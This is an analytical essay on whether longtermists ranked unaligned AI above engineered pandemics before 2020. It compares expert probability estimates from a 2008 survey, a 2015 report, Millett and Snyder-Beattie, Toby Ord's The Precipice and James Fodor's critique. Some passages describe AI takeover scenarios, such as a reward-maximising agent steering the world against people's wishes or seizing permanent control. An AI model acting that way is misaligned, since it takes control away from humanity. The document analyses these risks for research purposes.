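# Whether AI already outranked engineered pandemics in longtermist rankings before 2020

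## What it means for one risk to outrank another

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential catastrophes, events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or otherwise. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours illustrates why with two imagined nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people before civilisation recovers and one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but far worse if we also count the generations that would have followed.

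Longtermists spend much of their effort on two possible sources of such a catastrophe, unaligned AI and engineered pandemics. Unaligned AI is advanced artificial intelligence that pursues goals its makers did not intend. An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that people have deliberately modified or created. Biosecurity is the wider field of work on natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats.

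Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, which The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes as a loose movement of people who try to work out from evidence where their money and time will help others most. The article quotes the philosopher Richard Chappell, who gives the movement's three big causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a worldwide disaster, which may fall well short of extinction. Many effective altruists work on the first two causes and are not longtermists, so a poll of the movement is only a rough guide to what longtermists think.

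Two organisations matter especially for the comparison. 80,000 Hours, co-founded by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, advises people on how to do good with their careers and publishes a ranking of world problems. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving (ABC Color, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, 2026), makes grants with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

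### The claim

A common account holds that AI overtook biosecurity as the leading concern of longtermists after 2020. This can be true only if AI leads now and used to trail biosecurity, and evidence that AI leads now does not show that it used to trail.

Claims that AI now dominates are easy to find. *The soul of EA is in trouble* reports a growing sense that, among the most prominent organisations with roots in effective altruism, making AGI go well is "functionally all that matters". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn the same wide range of tasks as a person. *EA is more than longtermism* reports only that AI safety receives the most funding of the longtermist causes. Its chart of Open Philanthropy grants begins in January 2021, so it doesn't show which risk was ahead in 2019.

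Other accounts describe a different change over time. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea* follows the movement from a geeky effort in the 2000s to make charity more cost-effective to one in which many members want above all to stop AI from wiping out humanity. That could have happened whether or not AI ever ranked below pandemics. *Why we’re scared of AI and not scared enough of bio risks* (2023) criticises the sudden prominence of AI while dangerous pathogen research drew little concern. But it is about the attention of the American public and press, who had little reason to follow longtermist rankings.

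### Four senses of "outrank"

In the most literal sense, AI outranks engineered pandemics if it is more likely to cause a catastrophe. That probability needs a time span and a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, and thresholds differ a great deal. For instance, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a pandemic that kills over 100 million people in the next century at about the same level as the chance of large-scale nuclear war. A hundred million deaths would be among the worst disasters in history but would leave almost 99% of humanity alive, so the probability of such a pandemic can't sensibly be compared with an estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction.

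Importance covers how much is at stake overall, so it depends on how bad and how permanent a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is. It can also include outcomes other than catastrophes. Part of the argument at 80,000 Hours for putting AI first is that it may bring a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, with large benefits as well as new dangers. A reader who accepts that could rate AI as the more important problem while thinking a biological catastrophe more likely.

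Marginal priority is about where the next dollar or worker would do the most good. Coefficient Giving's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* lists three criteria for this: importance (a lot is at stake), neglectedness (few others are working on it) and tractability (there are clear ways to make progress). When a grantmaker ranks causes to decide what to fund next, as Open Philanthropy did in its early years, it is ranking them by marginal priority, so the order doesn't necessarily show which disasters are most likely.

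Finally, a risk can outrank another by receiving a larger share of money or people. This sense is the easiest to measure but the hardest to interpret as a statement of belief, because budgets lag behind opinions and also depend on how many good projects are available and what the work costs.

One risk can be more important overall while another is the better choice for some people to work on. In *Ajeya's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ajeya estimates existential risk at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, and calls AI a lot more important overall. She still argues that a number of generalists (people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and so on) should probably leave AI work for biosecurity, because biosecurity is so much more neglected.

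An invented example shows how the ranking can change with the measure used. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity this century at 5% for AI and 10% for engineered pandemics. Suppose also that 80% of such AI disasters would destroy the long-term future, compared with 10% of such pandemics. The chance of losing the long-term future is then 4% from AI and 1% from pandemics. Donors spend $200 million a year on AI and $20 million on pandemics. For simplicity, assume the two problems are equally tractable and that the good an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to the money already there. The next dollar is then worth 4/200 = 0.02 units in AI and 1/20 = 0.05 units in pandemics.

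So pandemics lead on probability and marginal priority, while AI leads on importance and money, and each of these people could truthfully say that their risk "ranks first". The probability ranking also depends on the threshold the forecasters were asked about. If they had been asked about existential catastrophe, the same beliefs would have put AI ahead on probability too, by four to one.

### The AI-to-bio ratio

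The AI-to-bio ratio gives a single number for comparing measures over time. It is the figure for AI divided by the figure for engineered pandemics or biosecurity on the same measure, so AI ranks higher when the ratio is above 1. On Ajeya's figures, the ratio for existential risk is between about 7 (20% divided by 3%) and 30 (30% divided by 1%). This range is much wider than either input's range because it combines the uncertainty in both.

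With an early value and a late value of the ratio, the possible histories are easy to tell apart:

- In a reversal, the ratio moves from below 1 to above 1. This is what "overtook" means.
- In a widening, it was already above 1 and grows. AI led before and leads by more now.
- In a narrowing, it was above 1 and shrinks without falling below 1.
- At parity it sits at about 1, or too close to 1 for the measure to separate the two risks. If AI pulls ahead from there, it has broken a tie, which is less than the common account asserts.

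There is also the case where the ratio stays below 1 throughout and AI never takes the lead.

In another version of the invented example, donors raise their spending on pandemics from $20 million to $100 million a year, and everything else, including AI spending, stays the same.

| Measure | Ratio before | Ratio after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity | 0.5 | 0.5 | AI trails throughout |
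| Importance | 4 | 4 | AI's lead does not change |
| Annual spending | 10 | 2 | Narrowing |
| Value of the next dollar | 0.4 | 2 | Reversal |

The order reverses in the last row because donors gave more to pandemics. The field became less neglected, so the next dollar there buys less, and AI moves ahead on marginal priority. A historian could therefore correctly report from the spending figures that pandemics were catching up, and from the advice to donors that AI had overtaken them.

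The comparison therefore has to stay within one measure. Suppose someone took the probability ratio from before (0.5) and the spending ratio from after (2) and announced that AI had overtaken pandemics. Neither series crosses 1, so the apparent crossing comes only from switching measures. This mistake is much easier to make with real evidence because the records are patchy. A researcher might have a probability survey for 2008 and a grants database for 2021, and be tempted to combine them. Even within a single measure, the question, the threshold and the kind of person answering have to stay the same. A survey that polled leaders of the movement one year and newcomers the next could show a reversal even if nobody had changed their views.

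The ratio can't be calculated from some of the evidence, because ordered lists show which risk ranks higher but not by how much. Survey ratings on a five-point scale are only a little better, since a cause with an average of 4 is not twice as important as one with an average of 2. On a logarithmic scale, a gap of a few points can stand for a factor of ten or more, so dividing one score by the other is meaningless. The ratio also misses changes that affect both risks equally. If everyone's estimates of both risks doubled, the ratio would stay the same, even though longtermists would be far more worried about AI.

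### What goes under each heading

The word "bio" in the ratio covers different things in different records. Most probability estimates that matter for the long-term future concern engineered pandemics, but organisations tend to rank and fund the whole field. When 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics, in 2014, it argued that major pandemics arise every few decades and that not much was being done to prepare for the next one. Natural outbreaks alone are enough to support that argument. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* category is similarly broad. The grants on its page include general support for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and biosecurity fellowships at the Council on Strategic Risks, and neither title distinguishes engineered threats from natural ones.

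This lowers the AI-to-bio spending ratio, because the biological total includes money for ordinary pandemic preparedness. But Open Philanthropy's *Current priorities* lists "science supporting biosecurity and pandemic preparedness" under scientific research, so counting only the grants labeled biosecurity misses that work and makes AI's lead look larger than it was.

A pandemic that somebody makes with the help of AI is harder to classify, because people count it under both risks. Qureshi (2026), in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, gives the use of AI to design novel bioweapons as a reason to work on AI risks. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund apparently also covers biological risks that AI amplifies, according to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki. By July 2024, Nathan Young, restating another commenter's view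 in *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed* (2024), had listed a shift towards policy work on this overlap, called "AI x bio", separately from the shift towards AI policy.

The ratio of AI risk to engineered-pandemic risk depends on where AI-assisted pandemics are counted. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* splits a 12% chance of catastrophe into 6% from humans losing control of AI and 6% from other routes, which include engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these pandemics account for 2 of the latter 6 percentage points, and that a forecaster puts all other engineered pandemics at 3%. Counting AI-assisted pandemics as AI risk gives a ratio of 12 to 3, or 4. Counting them as biological risk gives 10 to 5, or 2.

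Few forecasters say which convention they use. Ajeya explained hers when a reader asked in October 2025. She had largely taken the numbers from someone else, and she guessed that the 1–3% for biology includes people using AI to invent more dangerous pathogens and then releasing them, deliberately or accidentally, but excludes a misaligned AI using bioweapons in a takeover. She conceded that this exclusion probably tilts the comparison somewhat towards AI, because biodefence work would also help against that kind of attack.

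The ambiguity about how to assign the overlap between AI and biological risk makes comparisons over time less reliable, because the overlap has probably grown as AI has become more useful to biologists. An estimate from 2008 had much less overlap to assign. The AI category has also changed in other ways. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human* describes longtermists moving some of their attention from AI takeover to the danger that a few humans use AI to seize extreme power, and the current top entry at 80,000 Hours covers both. Some of any rise in the AI-to-bio ratio may therefore come from AI having become a bigger category.

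### Where "before" ends

The dividing line is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, since living through a pandemic could have changed how people judged biological risks. A judgement counts as "before" if somebody formed it before the pandemic, even if it was published in early 2020. This matters most for *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, whose estimates are much cited. It came out in March 2020, but Ord had to settle the text well before that. Likewise, a survey's date is when people answered it, and a grant's date is when the funder decided on it.

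Later recollections of pre-2020 views deserve less weight than records from the time. Qureshi writes that 80,000 Hours has argued since 2016 that AI could pose catastrophic risks, and that its concern is not a reaction to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. This is good evidence that the concern is old, but it doesn't establish where AI stood relative to pandemics in 2016. Nor does the fact that 80,000 Hours started writing about pandemics two years earlier.

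## Expert probability estimates from 2008 to 2019

Before 2020, hardly anyone published probabilities for both risks on the same scale. An early pair of figures comes from an informal survey of participants at a July 2008 conference for experts on global catastrophic risks, hosted by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results but not the number of respondents.

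### The 2008 survey

These are the median answers for superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and for engineered pandemics, with the AI-to-bio ratio worked out from them:

| Severity | AI | Engineered pandemic | AI-to-bio ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million dead | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| At least 1 billion dead | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Human extinction | 5% | 2% | 2.5 |

Experts rated engineered pandemics three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but they rated AI two and a half times as likely as engineered pandemics to kill everyone.

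The ranking flips because the AI figure falls much less than the pandemic figure as the disaster gets worse. The medians imply that about half of the AI disasters that kill a million people would cause extinction, as would practically all of those that kill a billion. For engineered pandemics, the shares are one in fifteen and one in five. The participants did not estimate these shares directly, and dividing one median by another is a crude way to get them, but the participants seem to have thought of AI as an all-or-nothing danger.

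The extinction row is closest to what longtermists care about, so by their standards AI already ranked above engineered pandemics in 2008. The match is imperfect because not every existential catastrophe is an extinction. But comparing the AI-to-pandemic ratio of 0.5 for a billion deaths with a later estimate for existential catastrophe, such as Ord's, could wrongly suggest that AI overtook engineered pandemics after 2008.

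The two questions also counted deaths differently. Participants estimated the total number of people killed by AI, but for engineered pandemics they estimated only the number killed in the single biggest one, so two pandemics that killed 600,000 people each would not reach the million mark. Asking about total deaths from engineered pandemics would, if anything, have raised the pandemic figures in the first two rows and widened their lead over AI. It would have made little difference to the extinction figures.

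Including natural pandemics, as a broader biosecurity category would, hardly changes the extinction comparison, because their median estimate was 0.05%. For events killing at least a billion people, natural pandemics alone matched AI at 5%, and for events killing at least a million, their median estimate was 60%.

AI tied for first place with weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision), each with a median estimate of 5% for extinction. All wars together came next at 4%. So AI ranked above engineered pandemics, but the participants did not rate it as the single greatest danger.

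Their advice to policymakers followed yet another order. Several argued for nuclear disarmament, although the median chance of extinction from nuclear war was only 1%. Sandberg and Bostrom also record much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. Participants disagreed more fundamentally about AI and other emerging technologies. Some wanted to avoid funding them, while others wanted crash programmes to ensure that the right people got them first. Biotechnology ranked below AI as an extinction risk but attracted more agreement about what to do next, perhaps because it was easier to think of something useful for a government to do about pathogens.

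### Pamlin and Armstrong's ranges

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) covered both risks in *12 Risks with infinite impact*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. According to the report's executive summary, the foundation was particularly concerned about climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, so it had no special stake in AI.

The report defines two levels of severity. An "infinite impact" is a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery, or the end of all human life. This definition is close to that of an existential catastrophe. An "infinite threshold" is a disaster that could set off a chain of events leading to an infinite impact.

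*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) reports estimates for a global pandemic in the next hundred years of 5% at the threshold and 0.0001% for infinite impact, a difference of a factor of 50,000. For nuclear war, the estimates are 5% and 0.005%, a difference of a factor of 1,000. Two risks with the same estimate at one severity can therefore differ by a factor of 50 at the other.

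The infinite-impact figures for AI and synthetic biology come from Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential-risk estimates. He gives 0–10% for AI and 0.0001% for synthetic biology (the design and construction of new organisms), which is the closest heading to engineered pandemics. Aird notes that he had not properly read the original report, so the synthetic biology figure warrants some caution. Even if the correct figure were 0.01%, a hundred times higher, the top of AI's range would still be a thousand times larger.

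The bigger difficulty is the range for AI, which runs from 0 to 10%. Dividing it by 0.0001% gives an AI-to-bio ratio between 0 and 100,000. Any AI risk above one in a million puts AI ahead, and that covers almost the whole range, but because the range starts at zero, its authors aren't committed to either order. The midpoint of 5% would give a ratio of 50,000, but there is no good reason to think they meant the midpoint.

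Rowe and Beard classify the probabilities as expert opinion. The work behind them included a literature review and two workshops on selecting risks, one with risk experts at the Future of Humanity Institute and one in London with people from the financial sector. Rowe and Beard complain that there was no transparent method for arriving at the probabilities. The sources for the pandemic figures also rely heavily on influenza, including actuarial models and a mortality estimate based on the 1918–20 pandemic, so they provide little information about pathogens engineered to be worse.

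The 2015 report is also not an independent check on the 2008 survey. The people Pamlin and Armstrong list in the report include Sandberg and Ord, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute. Rowe and Beard found that the 2008 survey was the only source for the report's probability of unknown risks.

### Three routes to a biological extinction risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) explain their calculations in much more detail in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. To assess whether preventing human extinction from disease was a good use of money, they estimated the risk in three ways.

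The first is to borrow the medians from the 2008 survey, 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one.

The second estimate starts from research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. A risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific suggested that accidents in American laboratories had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four because they assume a quarter of the research happens in the United States, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% per year. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, which here includes a permanent collapse of civilisation. The resulting annual risk of existential catastrophe is between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷.

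The third approach extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars, which roughly follow a power law: each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, the estimated share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 0.000014. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks this large lead to extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. For war, the share is (5 billion)^−0.41, or about 0.0001. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons cause a tenth of the extreme cases, and that a tenth of those lead to extinction, which gives an annual risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

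The next table converts these estimates to risk per century. For the last column, I hold AI fixed at the 2008 survey's 5%. This assumption is mine, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie give no estimate for AI.

| Route | Biological risk per century | AI-to-bio ratio with AI at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemic | 2% | 2.5 |
| 2008 survey, natural pandemic | 0.05% | 100 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 625 to about 31,000 |
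| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | about 360 to 1,000 |

The highest biological estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. It would be a mistake to conclude from one of the lower estimates that AI was thousands of times more dangerous. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figure of one in 10,000 somewhat arbitrary and excessively conservative, and they deliberately chose low numbers to test whether prevention would still be justified. They also point out that models built on historical data leave out the main source of future risk, technology that lets far more people build advanced bioweapons.

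Nobody has calculated the AI figure in the same way. Superintelligent AI had killed no one by 2017, so extrapolating from past deaths would give a risk of zero. Rowe and Beard think that historical data suit the study of dangerous pathogens and that expert opinion suits AI. Each choice is reasonable for its own field, but a comparison between the fields then partly measures the difference between the methods. The same people guessed at both risks only in the first row, where the AI figure is a modest 2.5 times the figure for engineered pandemics.

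The spread in pandemic estimates can also change which risk ranks first. A sceptic might put extinction from AI at 0.01% this century. Engineered pandemics would then be 200 times more likely than AI to end humanity if she accepts the survey's 2%, but AI would be about 60 times more likely if she accepts the lowest estimate from pathogen research.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie make a strong argument for biosecurity that holds whether AI or engineered pandemics rank higher. They considered a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems and assumed that it would cut existential biological risk by 1%. Counting future generations, each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $1,600, depending on the risk estimate. Even at $1,600, the programme is at least 100 times better value than if it were judged only by the smaller biological threats it would prevent. *Quantifying the probability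 of existential catastrophe* makes the related point that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability.

### The search for a biology-first estimate

If longtermists generally ranked pandemics above AI before 2020, some of them might have left estimates that showed it. Aird's database is a good place to look, since the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes it as an enlarged version of an earlier literature review. The 2008 survey and Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report are the only pre-2020 sources in the May 2020 copy that rate both risks at the existential level. The survey ranks AI first, the report leaves the order formally open, and no pre-2020 source in that copy clearly ranks pandemics first.

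Estimates that cover only one risk are also higher for AI than for biological risks. Katja Grace and colleagues' 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers is listed as giving a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from AI, such as extinction. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. No estimate for biological risks from the same period exceeds the 2% in the 2008 survey.

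These AI figures deserve little weight in a comparison, however, because they cover different outcomes and time spans, and because people who worry about AI are more likely to be asked for a number or to volunteer one. Some forecasters also had little confidence in their numbers. Christiano called his "kind of a random number". Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 report that gave a maximum of 10%, said in a 2014 interview that humanity's chance of not surviving AI was a third, or perhaps 40% or 50%, and that the number fluctuated a lot. He may have been assuming that somebody builds such an AI, which would partly explain why his figure was higher than the report's.

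The astronomer Martin Rees comes closest to dissenting. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite his 2003 book as giving humanity about a 50% chance of extinction, due in large part to technologies that would make bioweapons widely available. But Rowe and Beard quote Rees as putting the odds that our present civilisation would survive the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". That estimate covers the collapse of civilisation, which need not kill everyone, and it combines all causes, so it doesn't rank biology against AI. The database's entry for a 2002 paper by Bostrom is also a total risk, of probably at least 25%.

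The search is incomplete. Aird mentions several sources whose numbers he left out, including a 2014 photograph of estimates on a whiteboard at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he wasn't sure anyone had meant seriously. He also made at least one error, listing Millett and Snyder-Beattie's upper figure of 8 × 10⁻⁵ as an annual probability when the paper gives it as the risk per century. This overstates the biological risk in that model a hundredfold, yet the result is still well below the AI estimates. An estimate that ranked biological risk above AI may well exist, but it was not a prominent part of the published record.

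### How much weight guesses can bear

Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating their results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant zero. If more people did this for AI than for pandemics, the published medians overstate how risky respondents thought AI was relative to pandemics. They also warn of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Respondents were attending a conference on catastrophes, where they would have heard many vivid examples.

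Asking more people solves only some of these problems. Rowe and Beard explain that the usual argument for pooling opinions is the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer if each member judges independently and is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. People at the same conference may not judge independently, and if they share a bias, adding more of them only makes the group more confident. Estimates from different studies may not be independent either. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates or talked at length, so several similar numbers may be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates.

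The guesses may be poor evidence about AI, but they are good evidence of what the respondents believed, which matters more for a history of opinion. The 2008 conference drew specialists in many kinds of catastrophe, and the survey results don't separate longtermists from other respondents. The survey shows that ranking AI above engineered pandemics as an extinction risk was already common in this circle twelve years before COVID-19, but it can't establish that most longtermists did so. The ratio of 2.5 between the two estimates is also fragile, because people guessing at small probabilities tend to choose round numbers, and there are few of those between 2% and 5%.

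## The Precipice's estimates and those that followed

The best-known probabilities for both risks come from *The Precipice*, in which Ord (2020) gave his best guess at the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defended the numbers in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) reproduced Ord's table of estimates and queried several entries.

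| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
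| All risks together | 1 in 6 | 17% |

The 1 in 10 estimate for AI is three times the 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics. Including natural pandemics barely changes this ratio, since they raise the biological figure only from 3.33% to 3.34%. The separate entries add up to about 19%, slightly more than 1 in 6, but this sum overcounts cases in which more than one catastrophe would occur. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%.

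### When Ord formed the estimates

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* count as pre-pandemic, although the book went on sale in Britain on 5 March 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, he recalled that the pandemic began in late 2019, after he had finalized the text. He also referred to about five years of developments since he wrote the book, which puts the writing at around 2019.

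This is a later recollection, and Ord could have changed his estimates at a late stage. But if news of the outbreak had influenced him, it would more likely have raised his pandemic estimate than lowered it. The ratio of 3 would then understate how far ahead he had put AI in 2019.

The ordering may be much older than the final draft. Wiblin interviewed Ord about the book in 2017, and in 2020 he asked what Ord had changed his mind about since. Ord named climate change, which he had expected to be able to dismiss as an existential risk, and later added that nuclear war had turned out less dangerous than he first thought. He didn't mention changing how he ranked AI against pandemics. This is weak evidence, but if he had recently swapped his top two risks, he would probably have said so.

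### Where the numbers come from

For AI, Ord multiplied two guesses. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 1 in 10.

The first guess has some outside support. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the typical AI expert would say about 50%, and that surveys of the public give a similar answer. For the second, he said that people working on aligning AI with human values find it extremely difficult and aren't that hopeful. Their pessimism is a reason to worry, but it doesn't support 20% over, say, 10% or 40%.

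Ord's argument about natural pandemics starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The true natural risk must therefore be much lower, and Ord puts it at no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century. This record is an imperfect guide to pandemic risk today, because people now travel more but also have far better medicine. Ord thinks these changes leave the risk roughly the same.

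Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is over 300 times higher than his estimate for natural ones, mainly because somebody might be trying to cause a disaster. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing every host doesn't help them spread. The people running a weapons programme or a death cult, however, may want mass death. Ord also considered gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more deadly or infectious in order to study it, but he thought it added little to the existential risk because the results are only somewhat worse than wild strains. He guessed that, over the century, small groups that want to kill everyone are a bigger danger than states. Such groups have few resources today, but biological techniques spread quickly, and he gave examples of methods that students could use about a year after the breakthrough.

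Ord broke his AI estimate into two factors, both guesses that readers can dispute, but he did not break down his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics. He also said he had held back "quite a lot" when writing about the worst biological possibilities, for fear of helping someone carry them out. Readers therefore have to take much of the pandemic estimate on trust.

Both estimates allow for the efforts Ord expects people to make to reduce the risks. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks, he would put the total at about 1 in 3, twice his headline figure. He didn't give separate figures for AI and pandemics in that case. If he expected a stronger response to one of them, the ratio between the two risks would not be 3 without these efforts.

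### Whether a factor of three means anything

Ord warned that the estimates show only the right order of magnitude. In the table's caption, which Aird quotes, he wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The gap between AI and engineered pandemics is itself a factor of three, so an error of that size in either estimate could close it.

If the AI estimate is three times too high and the pandemic estimate is three times too low, the correct figures are 3.3% and 10%, and the pandemic risk is three times the AI risk. If the errors are reversed, the figures are 30% and 1.1%, and the AI risk is 27 times the pandemic risk.

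Errors of this size could change the order, but under simple assumptions they usually would not. If the two errors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between three times too low and three times too high on a logarithmic scale, AI stays ahead seven times out of eight. If a factor of three is instead one standard deviation, so that roughly a third of errors are larger, AI stays ahead about three times out of four. These are only illustrations, and the errors are probably not independent. A generally gloomy author would overestimate both risks, and this error would largely cancel out of the ratio.

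Aird was surprised that Ord claimed even this much precision, and suggested that uncertainty over orders of magnitude might be appropriate. He also pointed out that a high estimate has less room to be too low. The true risk from AI can't be more than ten times Ord's estimate of 10%, whereas the risk from engineered pandemics could be up to thirty times his estimate of 3.3%. Either risk could be thousands of times lower than he estimated.

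In the interview, Ord imagined a critic who put the risk from AI at 2%. He said this was not very different from his own 10%, since a little evidence can move someone by a factor of five on such an uncertain question, and the right actions would be much the same. That is reasonable if the question is whether to take AI seriously. But if this critic accepted Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, they would rank pandemics first, with a ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk of 0.6.

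Ord called it a strong but not unreasonable claim that humanity has a 95% chance of staying in control of smarter-than-human AI. Combined with his 50% chance that such AI arrives, this gives a risk of 2.5%, again below his figure for pandemics. With the other numbers fixed, AI ranks above pandemics only if the chance of losing control is above 6.7%.

The threefold gap between Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics is too small to show that AI is the greater danger, but it is much better evidence of what a leading longtermist thought in 2019. Ord's best guesses put AI first, and he knew how uncertain they were when he published them.

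### What counts as unaligned AI

The AI estimate mainly concerns a takeover. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* describes the kind of system involved, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for some actions and outcomes. With enough intelligence, the agent becomes extremely good at steering the world towards whatever earns the most reward, even when that conflicts with what people want.

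It is less clear what else the 1 in 10 estimate covers. Aird distinguishes this takeover scenario from several others. An AI might make a catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions, faithfully serve a malicious ruler, or pursue values that people think they hold but would reject on reflection. Even an AI that isn't an agent could do harm indirectly, for instance by making nuclear deterrence less stable. Ord's book mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to AI systems as "other threats", but Aird couldn't tell whether the estimate includes them.

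If Ord's 10% estimate leaves out misuse and gradual handover, his total for AI would be above 10%, which is more than 3 times his estimate for engineered pandemics. For example, if misuse and gradual handover added 5 percentage points, the ratio would be 4.5.

The type of outcome could matter more. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". An AI that seized control might keep people alive because they were interesting or useful to it, and he would still count this as an existential catastrophe because humanity would no longer decide its own future. If all of his engineered pandemic risk were extinction risk, AI would rank higher on extinction only if more than a third of his AI catastrophes killed everyone. Ord did not say what share would, and some of his pandemic risk may come from an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, which would lower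 that threshold.

So the small increase from the 2008 survey's extinction ratio of 2.5 to Ord's 3 can't be read as a trend.

### Fodor's objections

In an essay on the book, James Fodor argued that Ord had greatly overestimated both risks. Fodor broke each risk into steps, guessed the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplied the probabilities.

For human extinction from an engineered pandemic, his steps were:

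- A pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible (1%).
- It becomes technically feasible to make one within a century (10%).
- Somebody makes and releases it (20%).
- Public health measures fail in every major country (10%).
- Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late (10%).

The product is 0.000002, or two in a million, which is more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's estimate.

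The first step matters most to Fodor's argument. He took Ebola, which kills up to about 90% of the people it infects, as the deadliest disease that spreads readily between people. If 7,000 survivors are enough for humanity to recover, a pandemic would have to kill over 99.9999% of the population to prevent that. He doubted that any pathogen could be this lethal while spreading quickly, incubating for a long time and surviving in every climate, because improving one of these properties tends to worsen another. He cited an experiment that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, in which none of the ferrets infected that way died.

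Fodor also thought that the makers of such a pathogen would have to test it on many people, which would be hard to hide. Ord stressed that cheaper biotechnology gives more people the means to do harm, but Fodor replied that it also helps the much larger number of people working on defences.

For AI, he put the chance of human-level or better systems this century at 50%, as Ord did. He then gave a 10% chance each to the AI having the power to take over, having a reason to, and either causing extinction or keeping control permanently. These multiply to 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure.

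Fodor's main objection here was that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Ord had used Hitler and Stalin as examples of individuals who gained a large share of the world's power. Fodor answered that they took over existing governments through political skill and the loyalty of other people, which an AI without a body might struggle to win. He also thought Ord's argument assumed an AI that maximises a fixed reward, whereas real systems might settle for a good enough result, as people often do. He added that an AI ruler might later change its values, so its rule might not be permanent.

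He was also sceptical of the expert surveys. In the survey Ord relied on, researchers on average gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task by 2061. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2138, beyond the hundred years Ord's estimates cover.

These objections greatly lower both estimates, but they don't put pandemics ahead. Fodor estimates the risk at 0.0005 for AI and 0.000002 for pandemics, a ratio of 250, so he ranks AI further ahead than Ord did. The difference is partly due to definitions, because Fodor counts only extinction for pandemics but also counts permanent domination for AI. It also depends on how many steps each estimate includes, since one more step at 10% makes an estimate ten times smaller. Fodor warned that nobody should take his numbers very seriously.

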